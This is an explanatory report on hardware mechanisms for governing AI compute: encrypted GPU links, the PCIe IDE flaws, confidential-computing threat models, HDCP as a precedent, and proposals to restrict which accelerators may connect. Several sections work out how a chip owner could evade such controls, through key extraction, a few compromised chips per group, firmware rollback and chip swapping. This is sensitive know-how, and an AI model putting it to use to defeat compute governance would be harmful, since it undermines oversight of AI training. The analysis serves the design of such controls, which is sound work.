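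Protection slowed these programs by 19.5 percent on average. Encryption accounted for 8.2 percentage points, and the extra data sent with each message for the other 11.3. Every 64-byte block needed 28 bytes of security data, made up of a counter, a tag, the sender's identity and an acknowledgement. Na and colleagues reduced this by sharing one tag and one acknowledgement among 16 blocks, which works out to about 13 bytes per block.

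PCIe packets can carry more data than this, so IDE's tags take a smaller share. The following arithmetic assumes 256 bytes of data per packet and a 12-byte tag, and ignores the ordinary packet header:

- With one tag per packet, the extra traffic is 12 ÷ 256 = 4.7 percent.
- With one tag for eight packets, it is 12 ÷ (8 × 256) = 0.6 percent.

Each packet also carries the IDE prefix. If the prefix takes 4 bytes, it adds another 1.6 percent in both cases, bringing the totals to about 6 and 2 percent.

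The receiver has to collect all eight packets before it can check their shared tag. At 64 gigabytes per second, those 2,048 bytes arrive in about 32 nanoseconds, far less than the 10 to 15 microseconds that protected mode adds to an exchange between Blackwell GPUs.

### Why a switch cannot add encrypted numbers

Nvidia's NVSwitches can do part of an all-reduce. Each GPU sends its values to the switch, which adds them and sends the total to every GPU. This reduces traffic on the links and frees the GPUs for other work. The feature relies on multicast, in which the switch delivers one message to several GPUs.

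Blackwell's protected mode disables multicast (Verma and Drean; Asad and Grunseid). Verma and Drean explain that a protected Blackwell system keeps readable data from the switches, which suggests that the GPUs share encryption keys that the switches lack. Hopper's switches handle unencrypted data, so they can still sum it.

Qwen3.5-397B running on SGLang reportedly lost 61 percent of its performance without multicast, according to gentic.news' *Blackwell NVLink Breaks Confidential Compute, 61% Regression Reported*. This machine-written article credits a GitHub ticket from the cloud company Verda, by way of the research firm SemiAnalysis. It does not describe the test setup, so the number remains unconfirmed. NVIDIA's patched SGLang lost at most 7.5 percent on the same model. One of the patches lets a combined GPU operation run without multicast, so the 61 percent figure, if accurate, may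 apply to unpatched software.

A small example shows why the switch needs to read the data. AES-GCM compares each bit of a message with one bit of a secret stream and outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Suppose two GPUs send the numbers 3 and 1, written with four bits:

- The first GPU combines 0011 (3) with the stream 0101 and sends 0110, which is 6.
- The second combines 0001 (1) with the stream 1100 and sends 1101, which is 13.

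The switch adds 6 and 13 to get 19, which becomes 3 (0011) when only four bits are kept. A receiving GPU that knows both streams cannot recover the correct total, 4, because removing the first gives 6, removing the second gives 15 and removing both gives 10. The switch also cannot produce a valid integrity tag for the total without a key.

Other kinds of encryption do allow addition. *SecNDP* (2022) proposes one for untrusted processors placed near memory. In simplified form, each sender adds a secret number r to its value m. A device that adds two encrypted values gets

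(m₁ + r₁) + (m₂ + r₂) = (m₁ + m₂) + (r₁ + r₂),

and a receiver who knows r₁ and r₂ can subtract them. This works cleanly for whole numbers. Training usually uses floating-point numbers, which a computer rounds after each addition, so the values would need converting first.

A permitted-peers rule could avoid the problem more simply, because it does not require hiding data from the switch. The switch could have its own keys, as described earlier for UALink's in-network compute. This would preserve the faster all-reduce, but the authority would have to prevent the owner from tampering with the switches.

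### If links only authenticate at start-up

The design with the least overhead would have GPUs check each other's certificates and permits when the machine starts, then exchange unencrypted data as usual. It would need no bounce buffer, encrypted launches or integrity tags, and the switches could still add values. It would add only the time the checks take. NVIDIA says attestation in its current products is typically a one-time event at start-up and does not slow later inference requests.

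None of these benchmarks timed a check between two GPUs, so this estimate assumes that each check takes one second. In a rack of 72 GPUs, every GPU has 71 possible peers. Since 36 pairs can run their checks at once, checking every pair would take 71 rounds, or 71 seconds. That is about 0.003 percent of a 30-day training run. By comparison, Yin and Wang found that activating a group of GPUs for a protected tenant took 10 to 20 seconds.

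However, an owner could swap in another chip after the check. Repeating the check would make this harder. If training paused for 71 seconds every day, it would lose about 0.08 percent of its time, and if it paused every hour, about 2 percent. Running the checks in the background would take less time away from training, but an owner could still try to swap chips between checks.

A stronger design would keep NVLink encryption but leave the path between CPU and GPU unprotected. If Hopper is a fair control for Blackwell, NVLink encryption itself reduces bandwidth from 0.94 to 0.89 of normal, which makes large transfers take about 6 percent longer. In a training step that spends 30 percent of its time waiting for such transfers, this would add about 1.7 percent to the step time. The slowdown could be larger if each encrypted exchange also needed the firmware's setup work.

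Yin and Wang's tests also give an idea of how much bandwidth an owner would lose if NVLink blocked a connection. Two B300s in a protected virtual machine exchanged data over NVLink at 510 gigabytes per second. With NVLink disabled, Nvidia's communication software fell back to a network connection that carried about 10 megabytes per second, or about 51,000 times less. An owner could do much better by turning protection off and sending data over PCIe, which carried about 55 gigabytes per second between the CPU and a B300. That is only about nine times slower than NVLink, so PCIe would be usable for some kinds of training.

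## Vulnerability reports: where the protection has failed

In December 2025, the PCIe encryption standard was found to have three flaws. They could make a receiver act on old or misdirected data, but they did not let a device fake its identity. Key extraction threatens a permitted-peers rule more, because a stolen key does let one device pass as another, and the owner has physical access to the chips.

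### Three flaws in the PCIe specification

Four Intel employees, Arie Aharon, Makaram Raghunandan, Scott Constable and Shalini Sharma, found the flaws in the specification for IDE, which encrypts PCIe packets. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities, published them on 9 December 2025 in *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification*, three months after it notified the first manufacturers. Because the flaws were in the specification, a manufacturer could follow it correctly and still build a vulnerable device.

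AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025) attributes all three flaws to insufficient guidance in the specification. The request number in the table's second row is a label used to match a reply to its request.

| Flaw | Where the guidance fell short | What a receiver could accept |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden IDE Reordering (CVE-2025-9612) | Packet order and unique request numbers | Stale data, from packets repeated or out of order |
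| Completion Timeout Redirection (CVE-2025-9613) | Reuse of a request number after the first request has timed out | A reply that belongs to a different request, possibly another user's |
| Delayed Posted Redirection (CVE-2025-9614) | Clearing out old traffic when a device changes users and gets new keys | Writes left over from the previous user |

An attacker would need physical or low-level access to the link to exploit the three flaws. PCI-SIG said in a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2025) that all three could let such an attacker breach the isolation between protected environments, such as two tenants' confidential virtual machines.

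Of the 25 organisations CERT/CC listed, Intel and AMD said they were affected, and Nvidia, Dell, F5 and Keysight said they were not. The status of the other 19, including Google, Microsoft, Arm and Synopsys, was unknown. Intel's affected products were Xeon 6 server processors and a related line for network equipment, and AMD said its EPYC 9005 processors "may be impacted". Nvidia gave CERT/CC no explanation, but it may have said it was unaffected because its drivers still moved protected data through bounce buffers and did not use IDE.

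Intel (2025) rated each flaw low, at 1.8 out of 10 on the current version of the usual severity scale and 3.0 on the previous version. The US cybersecurity agency CISA rated the first flaw 5.1, or medium, on the previous version, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-9612* (2025). Intel and CISA scored the possible harm the same but disagreed about the difficulty. Intel assumed a complex attack by someone with high privileges on the machine, while CISA assumed a simple attack that needs no privileges. An owner already has every privilege on its own machine, so Intel's low score is less reassuring when the goal is to enforce a permitted-peers rule against the owner than when it is to protect a tenant. CISA recorded no known exploitation.

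PCI-SIG corrected the standard with an erratum to PCIe 6.0 and a draft change called "IDE TLP Reordering Enhancement". The change will become part of versions 6.5 and 7.1, and manufacturers can also apply it to devices built for version 5, though those devices need new firmware or hardware. Intel published guidance for each flaw and, for the third, recommended the first production release of TDX Connect. That release was still to come, so Intel's customers could not have relied on the feature much before the flaws became known.

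None of the three flaws affects SPDM authentication, so an unlicensed accelerator would still fail it. Replaying old packets from an approved chip would not help an owner much, because a training run needs fresh gradients at every step.

Because of the third flaw, if an authority withdrew a chip's permission by changing its link keys, a few writes from the old connection might still get through afterwards. That would be far too little data to sustain a training run.

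Mistakes survived in the IDE specification even though many companies implement it. Nvidia has not made the design of its NVLink encryption public, so fewer outsiders can look for mistakes there, and a lack of published flaws is weak evidence that there are none.

### Nvidia's threat model

Nertney and Mandakolathur's threat model, the list of attacks that Nvidia's protected modes should withstand, includes software attacks, basic physical attacks, software rollback, cryptographic attacks, and the rollback or replay of data. It excludes sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service.

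Nvidia follows the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, in setting these goals. The consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) classifies monitoring a bus or plugging a hostile device into a port as basic attacks. The consortium excludes sophisticated attacks, which typically need long or invasive access to the hardware, for example to scrape away parts of a chip or probe it with an electron microscope. It also excludes attacks on a processor during manufacture or while someone is loading its keys.

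Its stated goal is to ensure that attacks by a machine's owner or operator are not "economically or logically viable". It acknowledges that states and some academic institutions may weigh the costs differently. AMD and Intel set similar limits on what they protect against, according to *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025).

A tenant can tolerate the risk left by excluding physical attacks from the threat model, but for a permitted-peers rule this exclusion omits the main adversary. MITRE's *CRAF Annex C Threat Model* (2026), a public draft, contrasts confidential computing with embedded devices, where the adversary often has physical access. An accelerator under a permitted-peers rule would face the same kind of adversary as an embedded device, even though it would be in a data centre.

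Other designs that build on Nvidia's hardware inherit the same assumption. *PAL*M* (2026), a proposal for proving facts about how a model was trained or used, assumes the H100 is trustworthy and treats physical GPU swapping as out of scope. Swapping GPUs is one of the first things an owner would try in order to get around a rule about which chips may connect.

Some of Nvidia's defences also depend on the protected mode. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that a GPU in this mode disables JTAG, a standard debugging connection, and restricts what the server's remote-management controller can reach. A chip that enforced a rule on its owner would have to apply these restrictions in every mode.

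Attestation is also incomplete on Nvidia's B300 servers, where the host runs a program called Fabric Manager to set up the NVSwitches. Yin and Wang found that a tenant can verify that its GPUs are genuine and protected, but cannot yet verify Fabric Manager or the switches' routing tables. The tenant therefore has no signed evidence of which GPUs the switches connect, which is what a permitted-peers rule restricts.

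ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, says in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the technology can make attacks more complex but lacks security certifications. An authority would probably want an independent evaluation of whether the protection withstands a hostile owner, which is a harder test than protecting a tenant.

### When a key leaves its chip

In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers extracted secret keys from the confidential-computing systems of Intel and AMD processors and showed that this also defeated Nvidia's GPU attestation, as SecurityWeek and SC Media reported. With an extracted key, another device or even software alone can impersonate the genuine device.

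Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research does not change its position that such attacks are out of scope. According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD planned a fix. That position is consistent with their threat models, but an authority could not adopt it, because the chip's owner would be free to repeat the attack.

The researchers attacked the GPU through the CPU. Nvidia's GPU attestation relies on a confidential virtual machine, so it fails when an attacker can forge that machine's evidence. A rule that relied on the CPU to attest to each accelerator would have the same weakness. Accelerators that checked each other directly would avoid it, but attackers would then target the accelerators' own keys.

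### What an enforcing chip would need

Every chip should have its own identity key. If a whole production run shared one key, an attacker who extracted it from one chip would compromise them all. Unique keys also offer little protection if someone can compute them from a common secret. This happened to HDCP, the copy protection for video links, when its master key leaked.

An attacker who copies a chip's unique key can use it for many impostors, and a rule that admits any genuine chip would admit them all. If each permit instead named the chip's permitted peers, an impostor could join only the groups that the original chip could join. Peers could also refuse an identity already in use elsewhere, but they would need a shared record to detect the duplicate.

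The authority also needs a way to revoke a stolen identity, and the other chips have to enforce the revocation themselves, because Nvidia's online revocation check runs in software that the owner could skip. Permits that expire would work better, because the authority could revoke one by not renewing it. With 30-day permits, a stolen identity would remain useful for at most 30 days after the authority discovered the theft. Chips would need a clock, or a count of operating hours, that the owner could not reset.

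Firmware is a larger problem because one flaw can affect every chip running the same version. In August 2026, Intel disclosed high-severity flaws in its TDX module firmware, including improper authentication (Intel, 2026). It released updates, but an owner who benefited from such a flaw would want to keep the old version.

Intel planned to fix another flaw in the same module with an update that changes the processor's attestation responses. A tenant can then tell whether a machine has been updated and refuse to use it if not. If the owner is also the user, the chip itself has to reject outdated firmware. It could do this by storing a minimum firmware version in fuses, which can only change in one direction.

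That would stop an owner from going back to old firmware after an update, but not from declining the update. The authority could close this gap by issuing new permits only to chips with current firmware. Even then, some flaws would last as long as the hardware. The Confidential Computing Consortium warns that a broken cryptographic method built into hardware is generally impractical to replace.

The last requirement is to limit what an attacker gains by compromising one chip. The authorizing key should never be inside an accelerator, and each pair of accelerators should have its own session keys, because a shared group key would let one compromised chip expose all the others' traffic.

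### Tamper evidence and tamper-proofing

Nobody can promise a tamper-proof chip, which would have to defeat every physical attack. Designers can instead use a tamper-evident enclosure, which shows an inspector that someone has opened it, or a tamper-responsive enclosure, which detects the intrusion and disables the accelerator or erases its keys.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers tamper evidence useful where inspectors can examine the accelerators and misuse does not need to be prevented immediately. A tamper-evident enclosure could surround a single chip, a circuit board or a rack. A rack-sized enclosure would also cover the links inside it, so an owner could not swap a GPU without leaving evidence. But technicians would need an approved way to open and reseal the enclosure to replace failed parts. Any enclosure also has to let out a lot of heat.

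Tamper response usually needs a battery so that the sensors keep working when the machine is off. O'Gara and colleagues suggest exploring physical unclonable functions, which could remove the need for a battery. The device would compute a key from measurements of the enclosure's physical irregularities and use it to encrypt its secrets. Opening the enclosure would change the measurements, so the device could no longer recover the key.

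O'Gara and colleagues prefer prevention to detection because there are limits to how thorough inspections can be, and because prevention reduces the need to trust everyone with access to the hardware. They note that video surveillance, which many data centres already have, could supplement inspections.

### Would costly and visible evasion be enough?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that enforcement hardware can be imperfect as long as it makes evasion more expensive than compliance for companies and other non-state groups. Against states, it should leave evidence that inspectors can find, like the signs of diverted nuclear material that the International Atomic Energy Agency looks for. Ansari thinks even a state could not plausibly probe or alter thousands of chips one by one.

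This is a good reply to the objection that someone with a laboratory can always break a chip. If an owner had to break all 10,000 accelerators in a cluster, and each took one day of laboratory work, ten teams would need almost three years.

However, the owner may need to break far fewer chips, because a few compromised ones could carry averaged gradients between groups that are supposed to stay separate. For example, an owner with 7,200 accelerators in 100 permitted groups of 72 might compromise one chip in each group. If each chip took a team one day, ten teams would finish in ten days. At an assumed $100,000 per chip, the work would cost $10 million, which a company with that much hardware could probably afford.

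The 100 compromised chips would also have to carry enough data. For a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, one set of gradients is 200 gigabytes. Averaging it around a ring of 100 chips requires each to send about twice that, or 400 gigabytes. Over PCIe at 64 gigabytes per second, this takes

400 ÷ 64 = 6.25 seconds.

Ansari cites INTELLECT-1, a decentralised training run that synchronised only once every 38 minutes. At that interval, the 6.25-second delay takes up about 0.3 percent of the time, though it would severely slow training if the groups exchanged updates at every step. This estimate assumes that the network between the compromised chips is as fast as PCIe, and it is still uncertain whether training with such rare updates can produce models as good as the best ones.

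Evasion on this scale would at least be open to detection. Suppose inspectors examine s chips at random out of N, of which b show signs of tampering. The chance that they miss every tampered chip is approximately

(1 − s/N)ᵇ.

With N = 7,200 and b = 100, inspecting about 210 chips gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one compromised chip. If the permitted groups were ten times larger, the owner would need only ten compromised chips, and inspectors would have to examine about 1,860. Smaller groups therefore force the owner to compromise more chips, which makes evasion easier to detect, but they also restrict legitimate users more.

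These figures assume that the owner declares every chip and that inspectors always recognise tampering. An owner could hide a compromised chip and report it as broken, so inspectors would also need a register of chips and proof that missing ones were destroyed. Smuggled chips would never appear in the sample. Finding a tampered chip after a 30-day training run does not undo the training, so inspectors would have to visit more often than every 30 days or rely on a penalty large enough to deter the owner.

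Ansari's argument about scale applies only to physical attacks. A firmware flaw could let an owner evade the rule on thousands of chips at once without opening any of them, so the seals would stay intact. Ansari considers supply-chain compromise the more serious threat from states, because a backdoor added during design or manufacture could affect an entire production run. Inspectors checking for opened enclosures would not find such a backdoor either.

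## A deployed precedent: HDCP links that refuse unlicensed devices

A Blu-ray player will refuse to send a protected film to an unlicensed television or recorder, even if the same person owns both devices. It does this using High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), which runs on HDMI and other video links. Intel developed HDCP, and the first specification, Digital Content Protection LLC's *High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (2000), appeared in February of that year. W3C's *Encrypted Media Extensions HDCP Version Registry* (2025) lists versions up to 2.3. HDCP is therefore a long-standing example of links that reject equipment their owners want to connect.

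### The licensor and its keys

Digital Content Protection LLC licenses HDCP on Intel's behalf. A manufacturer signs the licence, pays an annual fee and buys the secret device keys that its products need. According to the company's *How is HDCP implemented?*, a million keys cost $10,000, or one cent each, and manufacturers pay no per-product royalty.

The licence also sets rules for how products must behave and how well they must resist tampering. Manufacturers can test their own products, but Digital Content Protection LLC's *HDCP License Agreement* (2024) allows the licensor to audit their records and to buy products on the open market and examine them. People who buy a television sign no agreement, and a compliant player gives its owner no way to send a protected film without the check.

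### The handshake

Digital Content Protection LLC's *HDCP Interface Independent Adaptation Specification* (2012) describes the steps below, which HDCP 2.2 uses when a player and a television connect for the first time.

1. The television sends a certificate signed by the licensor, containing an identity number and a public key. The player checks the signature.
2. The player encrypts a random master key with the television's public key and sends it. It also looks for the television's identity number on a list of revoked devices, and stops if the number is there.
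3. The television decrypts the master key and has one second to return a value that proves it.
4. The player sends a random number, and the television has 7 milliseconds to return the correct response. The licensor added this "locality check" to keep films within one home or building.
5. The player sends a session key and encrypts the film with AES.

The player has no certificate or private key of its own. Its only permanent secret is a number that all HDCP devices share, so the television cannot identify the player. Checking only the receiver suits copy protection, where the concern is a film reaching the wrong device. Two accelerators both send and receive gradients, so each would have to check the other.

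The locality check could be useful for accelerators if the time limit were much shorter. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a 7-millisecond round trip could in principle reach a device 700 kilometres away. A limit of one microsecond would reduce that to 100 metres, which could stop chips in distant buildings from passing the check. The chips would need dedicated circuits to respond that quickly.

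### Counting the attached devices

HDCP also limits how many devices can receive a film from one output. A repeater, such as a home-cinema amplifier, decrypts the film, re-encrypts it and passes it on. It also collects the identity numbers of every device connected below it and reports them to the player. Version 2.2 allows up to 32 devices and four levels of repeaters. The older limits, given in Intel's *HDCP 1.3 RX Architecture*, were 127 devices and seven levels.

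HDCP's limit on the number of connected devices resembles a cap on the size of a training cluster, but counting is easier for video because a film flows outward from one player, which can count every device downstream. Accelerators exchange data in all directions, so no single chip is naturally placed to count the others. HDCP also relies on repeaters to report accurate counts, much as a cluster cap would rely on the cluster's switches.

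### Revoking a device

If someone steals a television's key, the licensor can add the television's identity number to a signed revocation list. These lists reach players along with films, and ATSC's *System Renewability Message Transport* (2021) specifies how to broadcast them. A player replaces its stored list only if the new one has a higher version number and a valid signature. An owner therefore can't restore an old list, but a player that receives only old films may never get a new one.

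Every version 2 device must be able to store a list of 5,116 bytes, of which 4,720 hold identity numbers. Each number takes five bytes, so the list has room for 944 devices. The format allows longer lists, but older devices don't have to store the extra part. If accelerators used a list of this size, it would have room for less than 1 percent of the chips in a cluster of 100,000.

HDCP accepts any licensed device that is not on its revocation list, whereas a permitted-peers rule would refuse any chip the authority had not approved.

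The licensor can revoke a device if its keys have been cloned, stolen or disclosed, or if a court, the US National Security Agency or another competent government authority requires it. Breaking the licence's design rules is not enough by itself. If the manufacturer objects, the licensor normally has to wait for an arbitrator's decision. A similar procedure for accelerators would protect against mistaken revocations, but a 30-day training run could finish before the arbitrator decided.

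Neither the licence nor the specification gives a count of revoked devices, so it is unclear how often, if ever, the licensor has used this power.

### How version 1 lost its master key

In version 1, the licensor computed every device's keys from one master secret. In 2001, Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues warned in *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* that the keys from about 40 devices could be enough to reconstruct it. Someone with the master secret could impersonate any device and create new identities that were not on any revocation list.

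The weakness came partly from a limit on cost. HDCP's designers told Crosby and colleagues that the system had to fit in fewer than 10,000 logic gates (the basic building blocks of a chip), so the designers invented their own cryptography. Crosby and colleagues estimated that a secure design using conventional methods would take under 30,000 gates, and recommended abandoning HDCP's scheme.

Five years later, Princeton CITP's *HDCP Could Have Been Better* (2006) found no sign that the warning had changed the film industry's plans. On 14 September 2010, news broke that someone had posted the master key online, and Intel confirmed two days later that the key was real, according to Silicon UK's *Intel Admits Theft Of Copy Protection Protocol*. In Yam's *Intel Threatens to Sue HDCP Crack Users*, Intel's spokesman said that someone had worked the key out mathematically and that the company did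 not believe anyone had leaked it.

Intel maintained that HDCP would "remain effective", citing several hundred licensees and legal remedies against anyone who built a device to get around the protection (TechPowerUp, 2010). Intel's position had some merit. An article quoted in Schneier on Security's *Master HDCP Key Cracked* (2010) noted that HDCP needs custom hardware, so black-market equipment was a likelier danger than a free program that anyone could download.

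Legal action works best against companies that advertise and sell such equipment. An AI company that modified its own accelerators would have nothing to advertise, so an authority would find the modifications harder to discover.

### The redesign and the older devices

HDCP 2.0 came out in October 2008, almost two years before the master key appeared. The licensor presented it mainly as a way to support wireless links and compressed video, but it also replaced the custom cryptography with standard RSA and AES. Each receiver now had its own key pair and a certificate signed by the licensor, so stealing device keys, even in large numbers, no longer revealed the licensor's signing key. The licensor still issued the private keys, which gave thieves a chance to copy the keys before they reached a device.

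Although the protocol used standard methods, there were mistakes in how it combined them. *A cryptanalysis of HDCP v2.1* (Cryptography Engineering, August 2012) examined weaknesses in version 2.1, which dated from 2011. Version 2.2, whose specification is also dated August 2012, changed how a player and a television protect a key that they keep for later sessions.

Older devices were harder to fix. The licence bars the licensor from making changes that would stop existing products from working with new ones, and the licensor still lists version 1 keys for sale. Version 2.2 instead lets a content owner mark a film so that repeaters won't pass it to version 1 devices. Accelerators would have a similar problem with Hopper GPUs, which have no NVLink encryption.

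### When licensed equipment fails

HDCP has also caused trouble for people using licensed equipment. Crestron's *The Complexities of HDCP* describes the system as "plagued by interoperability issues". ClearOne's *Solving digital media related av problems, Hdcp keys continued* says that authentication often causes long delays when users of large installations switch to a new source. Version 1 allows 127 devices, but ClearOne found that players generally supported as few as ten displays, and some only one.

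Both companies sell audiovisual equipment, and ClearOne was promoting its own remedy. Neither gives a failure rate. But their complaints suggest that a link that nominally follows a specification can still reject legitimate equipment.

### Televisions and accelerators compared

The entries for accelerators in this table are approximate.

| | HDCP | AI accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Number of devices | Many millions, spread across homes | Millions, with more than 100,000 in some clusters |
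| Number of manufacturers | Several hundred licensees | A few major chip designers |
| Price per device | Often a few hundred dollars | Often tens of thousands of dollars |
| Inspection of sites | Impractical in homes | Practical at declared data centres |
| Value of one compromised key | Lets copied devices receive films until the licensor revokes the key | Lets impostors join any group open to the original chip |
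| Harm from a wrongful refusal | A blank screen | Idle accelerators and perhaps a stalled training run |

Accelerators cost far more than televisions, so the original cost argument for HDCP's weak cryptography doesn't apply to them. If better security hardware cost $100 per device, it would add a third to the price of a $300 television but only about 0.3 percent to the price of a $30,000 accelerator. An authority would also have far fewer manufacturers to supervise than HDCP's licensor does.

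Accelerator links have another advantage over HDCP. A single breach is enough to release a film, because anyone with an unprotected copy can make more. A training run needs its chips to keep exchanging data for weeks, so an owner gains little from a brief breach. A compromised key that kept working throughout the run would be more serious.

Wrongful refusals are more of a problem for accelerators. Suppose that each of 10,000 chips has a one in 10,000 chance of wrongly failing its check. The chance that all of them pass is

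0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.37,

so about 63 percent of attempts to start a run would include at least one wrongful refusal. At an assumed $2 per accelerator per hour, leaving the whole cluster idle for one hour would cost $20,000. The operator could keep spare chips ready, but only if the spares already had permission to join.

The strongest lesson from HDCP is to avoid any secret from which someone could compute every chip's key. Other lessons are to use established cryptography, invite outside review before manufacture, and plan for the years when old and new devices coexist. HDCP's revocation lists and one-way check are poor models for accelerators.

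### Is this digital rights management?

Digital rights management (DRM) technology controls how people use digital works they have bought or rented. Security researcher Rohlf (2024) considers hardware-enabled AI governance "conceptually very similar" to DRM in its design, enforcement and implementation. In the schemes he discusses, a GPU would check a signed licence before doing certain work. He expects a state to spend far more on breaking such a scheme than anyone spends on unlocking phones.

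HDCP's licensor says HDCP is not DRM, because DRM determines whether a customer has the right to watch something, while HDCP only secures the cable. By that definition, a permitted-peers rule is closer to DRM than HDCP is, because it would determine which genuine chips may work together.

Rohlf argues that the resources needed for an attack should grow at least in proportion to the number of chips the attacker wants to free. HDCP version 1 failed this test because each device after the first 40 or so took almost no additional resources to attack. He also warns that an enforcement scheme gives no protection unless every sufficiently powerful GPU includes it, because buyers would choose GPUs without it.

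One reply to the DRM comparison is that a few thousand large data centres are easier to police than millions of homes. This argument works well for companies that declare their sites and admit inspectors, but much less well for smuggled chips or a state that refuses inspection.

HDCP also has leverage that inspections would not replace. Films usually reach a player already encrypted, and film companies may withhold high-definition versions from equipment without HDCP, so viewers who choose unprotected equipment could lose access to those versions. An AI company already has its training data and produces the gradients itself, so it would lose nothing by using accelerators that never check their peers, as long as it could buy enough of them.

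## Design proposals: admitting only permitted chips

Researchers have proposed a stricter rule than HDCP's, under which an AI accelerator would exchange data at full speed only with a named group of other chips. The proposals differ in where the check would happen and how a group could change after its chips leave the factory.

### The Fixed Set

In 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, proposed the Fixed Set, a design in which chips in a preauthorized group, or pod, could communicate with each other at high bandwidth but with anything outside the pod only slowly. A buyer could run finished models on a pod or train small ones, but could not efficiently combine hundreds of pods to train a large model.

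The RAND proposal was meant to make some exports possible. US rules use performance thresholds to restrict sales of advanced AI chips, in categories 3A090 and 4A090. The RAND paper's subtitle, as reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, refers to "Developing Technical Solutions to Exempt Items" that would otherwise fall into those categories. A government might allow sales of fast chips if buyers could not build supercomputers from them. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* instead proposes keeping the current controls and extending them to less secure chips. It lists selling chips in fixed sets as a possible way to enforce export rules.

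Ansari traces one figure for the outside limit, less than 1 gigabyte per second, to a request for comment from the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the export controls. An H100's NVLink bandwidth is more than 900 times that.

In O'Gara and colleagues' version, chips would check for unauthorized changes, such as modified firmware or an extra chip connected to the pod, and would stop working if they found one. Shutting down is a severe penalty for a technician's wiring mistake, and refusing the extra connection would enforce the same rule. O'Gara and colleagues, who include Kulp, also point out that chips in large clusters fail regularly, which is a problem for a group of chips fixed in advance.

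### Verifiable cluster configuration

The Fixed Set is one form of what O'Gara and colleagues call verifiable cluster configuration, which means proving which accelerators are connected to each other and, if a rule requires it, limiting how many can be connected. Their alternative to the Fixed Set is an adjustable cap, under which each chip would authenticate its peers and accept only a certain number of them. A trusted body, such as a regulator, could change the cap, and chips would drop connections if it were lowered.

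However, capping each chip's peers does not cap the size of the cluster. In a ring all-reduce, each chip needs only two peers, even in a cluster of 10,000 chips. The cap has to apply to the whole connected group, and a chip cannot determine the size of that group from its own ports alone.

Cluster-management software can map the whole layout, but the owner controls that software. Switches and network cards detect only the devices plugged into them. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting everything that leaves an accelerator and limiting who receives the keys. The owner could still plug in any cable, but a chip without the key could not use the data it received.

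### Guarantee processors

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving this job to a separate guarantee processor. The design, called flexHEG, places this processor between the accelerator and the outside world and seals both in a tamper-proof enclosure. The guarantee processor encrypts outgoing data and proves where it came from, so guarantee processors on different accelerators can identify each other. The design would be open source so that rival governments could inspect it.

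FlexHEGs could support many kinds of rules, several of which involve links. An owner could prove that its accelerators were in small clusters with little outside bandwidth, and so avoid closer checks on its work. A data-centre operator could prove that all the accelerators it had bought were still connected to each other and that nobody had diverted any.

Petrie and colleagues also suggest a fallback in which accelerators with an expired licence could keep working in clusters up to a maximum size. This is milder than the operating licences described by CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, under which a chip's functioning would depend on a licence key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically.

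*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* sets out how such a cluster would form:

1. The process starts from a declared map of which devices will send data to which.
2. Each guarantee processor reads the map to find its recipients.
3. It obtains their public keys, either from an outside governance system that approves the connections or from a local table.
4. It generates a random session key for its own outgoing data.
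5. It encrypts that key for each approved recipient and sends it.
6. The recipients decrypt the key and can optionally check that the sender has approval.
7. They load the key into their decryption hardware.

The local table would typically come from the manufacturer and show only which devices are genuine. Enforcing a permitted-peers rule therefore requires step 3 to use either the governance system or a table signed by an authority. The check in step 6 would have to be mandatory. The sender would also have to sign the key in step 5, because otherwise the recipient could not be sure who had sent it. The outline does not mention this signature.

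Each device uses one key for all its recipients because accelerators often send the same data to many others. A group of 72 devices would need 72 keys, compared with 2,556 if every pair had its own. But a compromised device that receives data from all the others would hold all of their keys. If the owner copied those keys to unapproved accelerators, those accelerators could read the whole group's traffic and send data in any member's name. With a separate key for each pair, the stolen keys would cover only the compromised device's own 71 connections. Under the proposal, each device could occasionally sign a digest of the data it has sent, which would expose forged messages but would not stop unapproved accelerators from listening.

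### A "speculative" rating

Ansari surveys 20 hardware mechanisms and gives chip-level networking limits the lowest feasibility rating, "speculative", which means the concept has no clear route to implementation. Ansari rates limits that use equipment outside the chip "near-term", which means they need engineering work but no fundamental research.

NVLink already provides fast connections within a pod, but Ansari finds that the restriction on bandwidth outside the pod "does not yet exist". Ansari also finds no quantitative analysis of which bandwidth limit would block frontier training but still allow legitimate scientific computing. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

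The rating seems fair for the bandwidth limit but too low for the check on which chips may join. Blackwell GPUs already have device identity keys, signed firmware and NVLink encryption, which provide most of what the check needs. In an April 2026 paper, Ansari also says GPU confidential computing cannot support multiple GPUs, but Corvex had announced encrypted traffic between GPUs a month earlier.

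### A worked design

The following illustrative design combines parts of these proposals with existing standards. It assumes a rack of 72 accelerators and an authority that holds the authorizing key.

1. **Manufacture.** Each chip generates a device identity key, and the manufacturer signs its certificate. The manufacturer also fixes the authority's public key in the chip as a trust anchor that the owner cannot replace.
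2. **Approval.** The owner sends the 72 device certificates to the authority, which checks that they are genuine and that no chip is in another current group. It then signs a group certificate. This contains a group number, a version number, an expiry limit, the oldest permitted firmware version and a fingerprint of each device certificate.
3. **Installation.** The owner loads the group certificate into every chip. Each chip checks the signature, finds itself on the list and records the version number in a counter that can only go up.
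4. **Power-on.** Every NVLink port starts closed and passes only the short messages needed for the next step.
5. **Mutual check.** Chips A and B prove their identities to each other through a signed key exchange and report their firmware. Each looks for the other on its own copy of the list, and both copies must be the same version.
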